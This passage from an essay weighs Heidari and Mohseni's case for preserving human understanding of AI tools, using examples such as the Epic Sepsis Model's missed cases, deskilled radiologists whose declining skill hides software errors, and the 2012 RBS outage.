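The hardest objection is that if AI could find a cure years sooner by doing all the research itself, people would die while scientists insisted on understanding each step. Heidari and Mohseni would allow an exception when the stakes are exceptionally high, the people affected or their representatives decide on it democratically, and researchers disclose it and give priority to explaining the results later. People would still choose the goals. Heidari and Mohseni admit that this doesn't fully resolve the objection, since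 money spent on explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent on finding another.

The exception is reasonable, but a democratic decision takes time too. If a disease killed 10,000 people a month, a three-month debate about whether to hurry could lead to as many as 30,000 deaths. Governments would have to agree in advance on which emergencies qualify. Cases short of an emergency are harder, because many diseases kill people steadily without seeming exceptional. Delay in these cases is justified only if the value of understanding outweighs the deaths, and Heidari and Mohseni do not say how to compare the two.

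### Noticing when a tool fails

Heidari and Mohseni's practical argument is that a society which no longer understands its tools can't recognise or correct its own mistakes. This claim is too strong, because people can often tell that a tool is failing without being able to do its job.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who compared its warnings with the records of 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. The hospitals' doctors knew how to diagnose sepsis, but this skill was not enough to reveal the problem because they saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not judge the program's overall record.

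People who have forgotten how to do a task can still check the results if anyone can observe the outcome, as with a weather forecast. Checking is harder when it takes the same skill that people have stopped using. If the software and the endoscopist both miss an adenoma, nobody records it. Without anyone who can search a colon well unaided, the first sign of a faulty program might be a rise in cancers years later.

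A tool can even look better when its users become less skilled or vigilant. Suppose a hospital estimates how many cancers its software misses by counting the ones its radiologists catch. If they perform like the British readers working alone, they will report about 71 of every 100 cancers the software misses. If they perform like the same readers using AI, they will report about 39. The software would be no better, but its recorded failures would fall by almost half. To avoid this, the hospital could have some radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's answers, and make sure they practise enough to do it well.

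People also need to be able to carry on after they find a failure. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland installed a faulty software update, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments. Customers noticed straight away, but the bank took days to find the cause and repair its records. A hospital that switches off a faulty program needs staff who can do the work that same afternoon. The Norwegian endoscopists could apparently still work unaided after some months with AI, but the accountants could not after ten years, so it would be unwise to wait for a breakdown to find out whether staff can still do the work.
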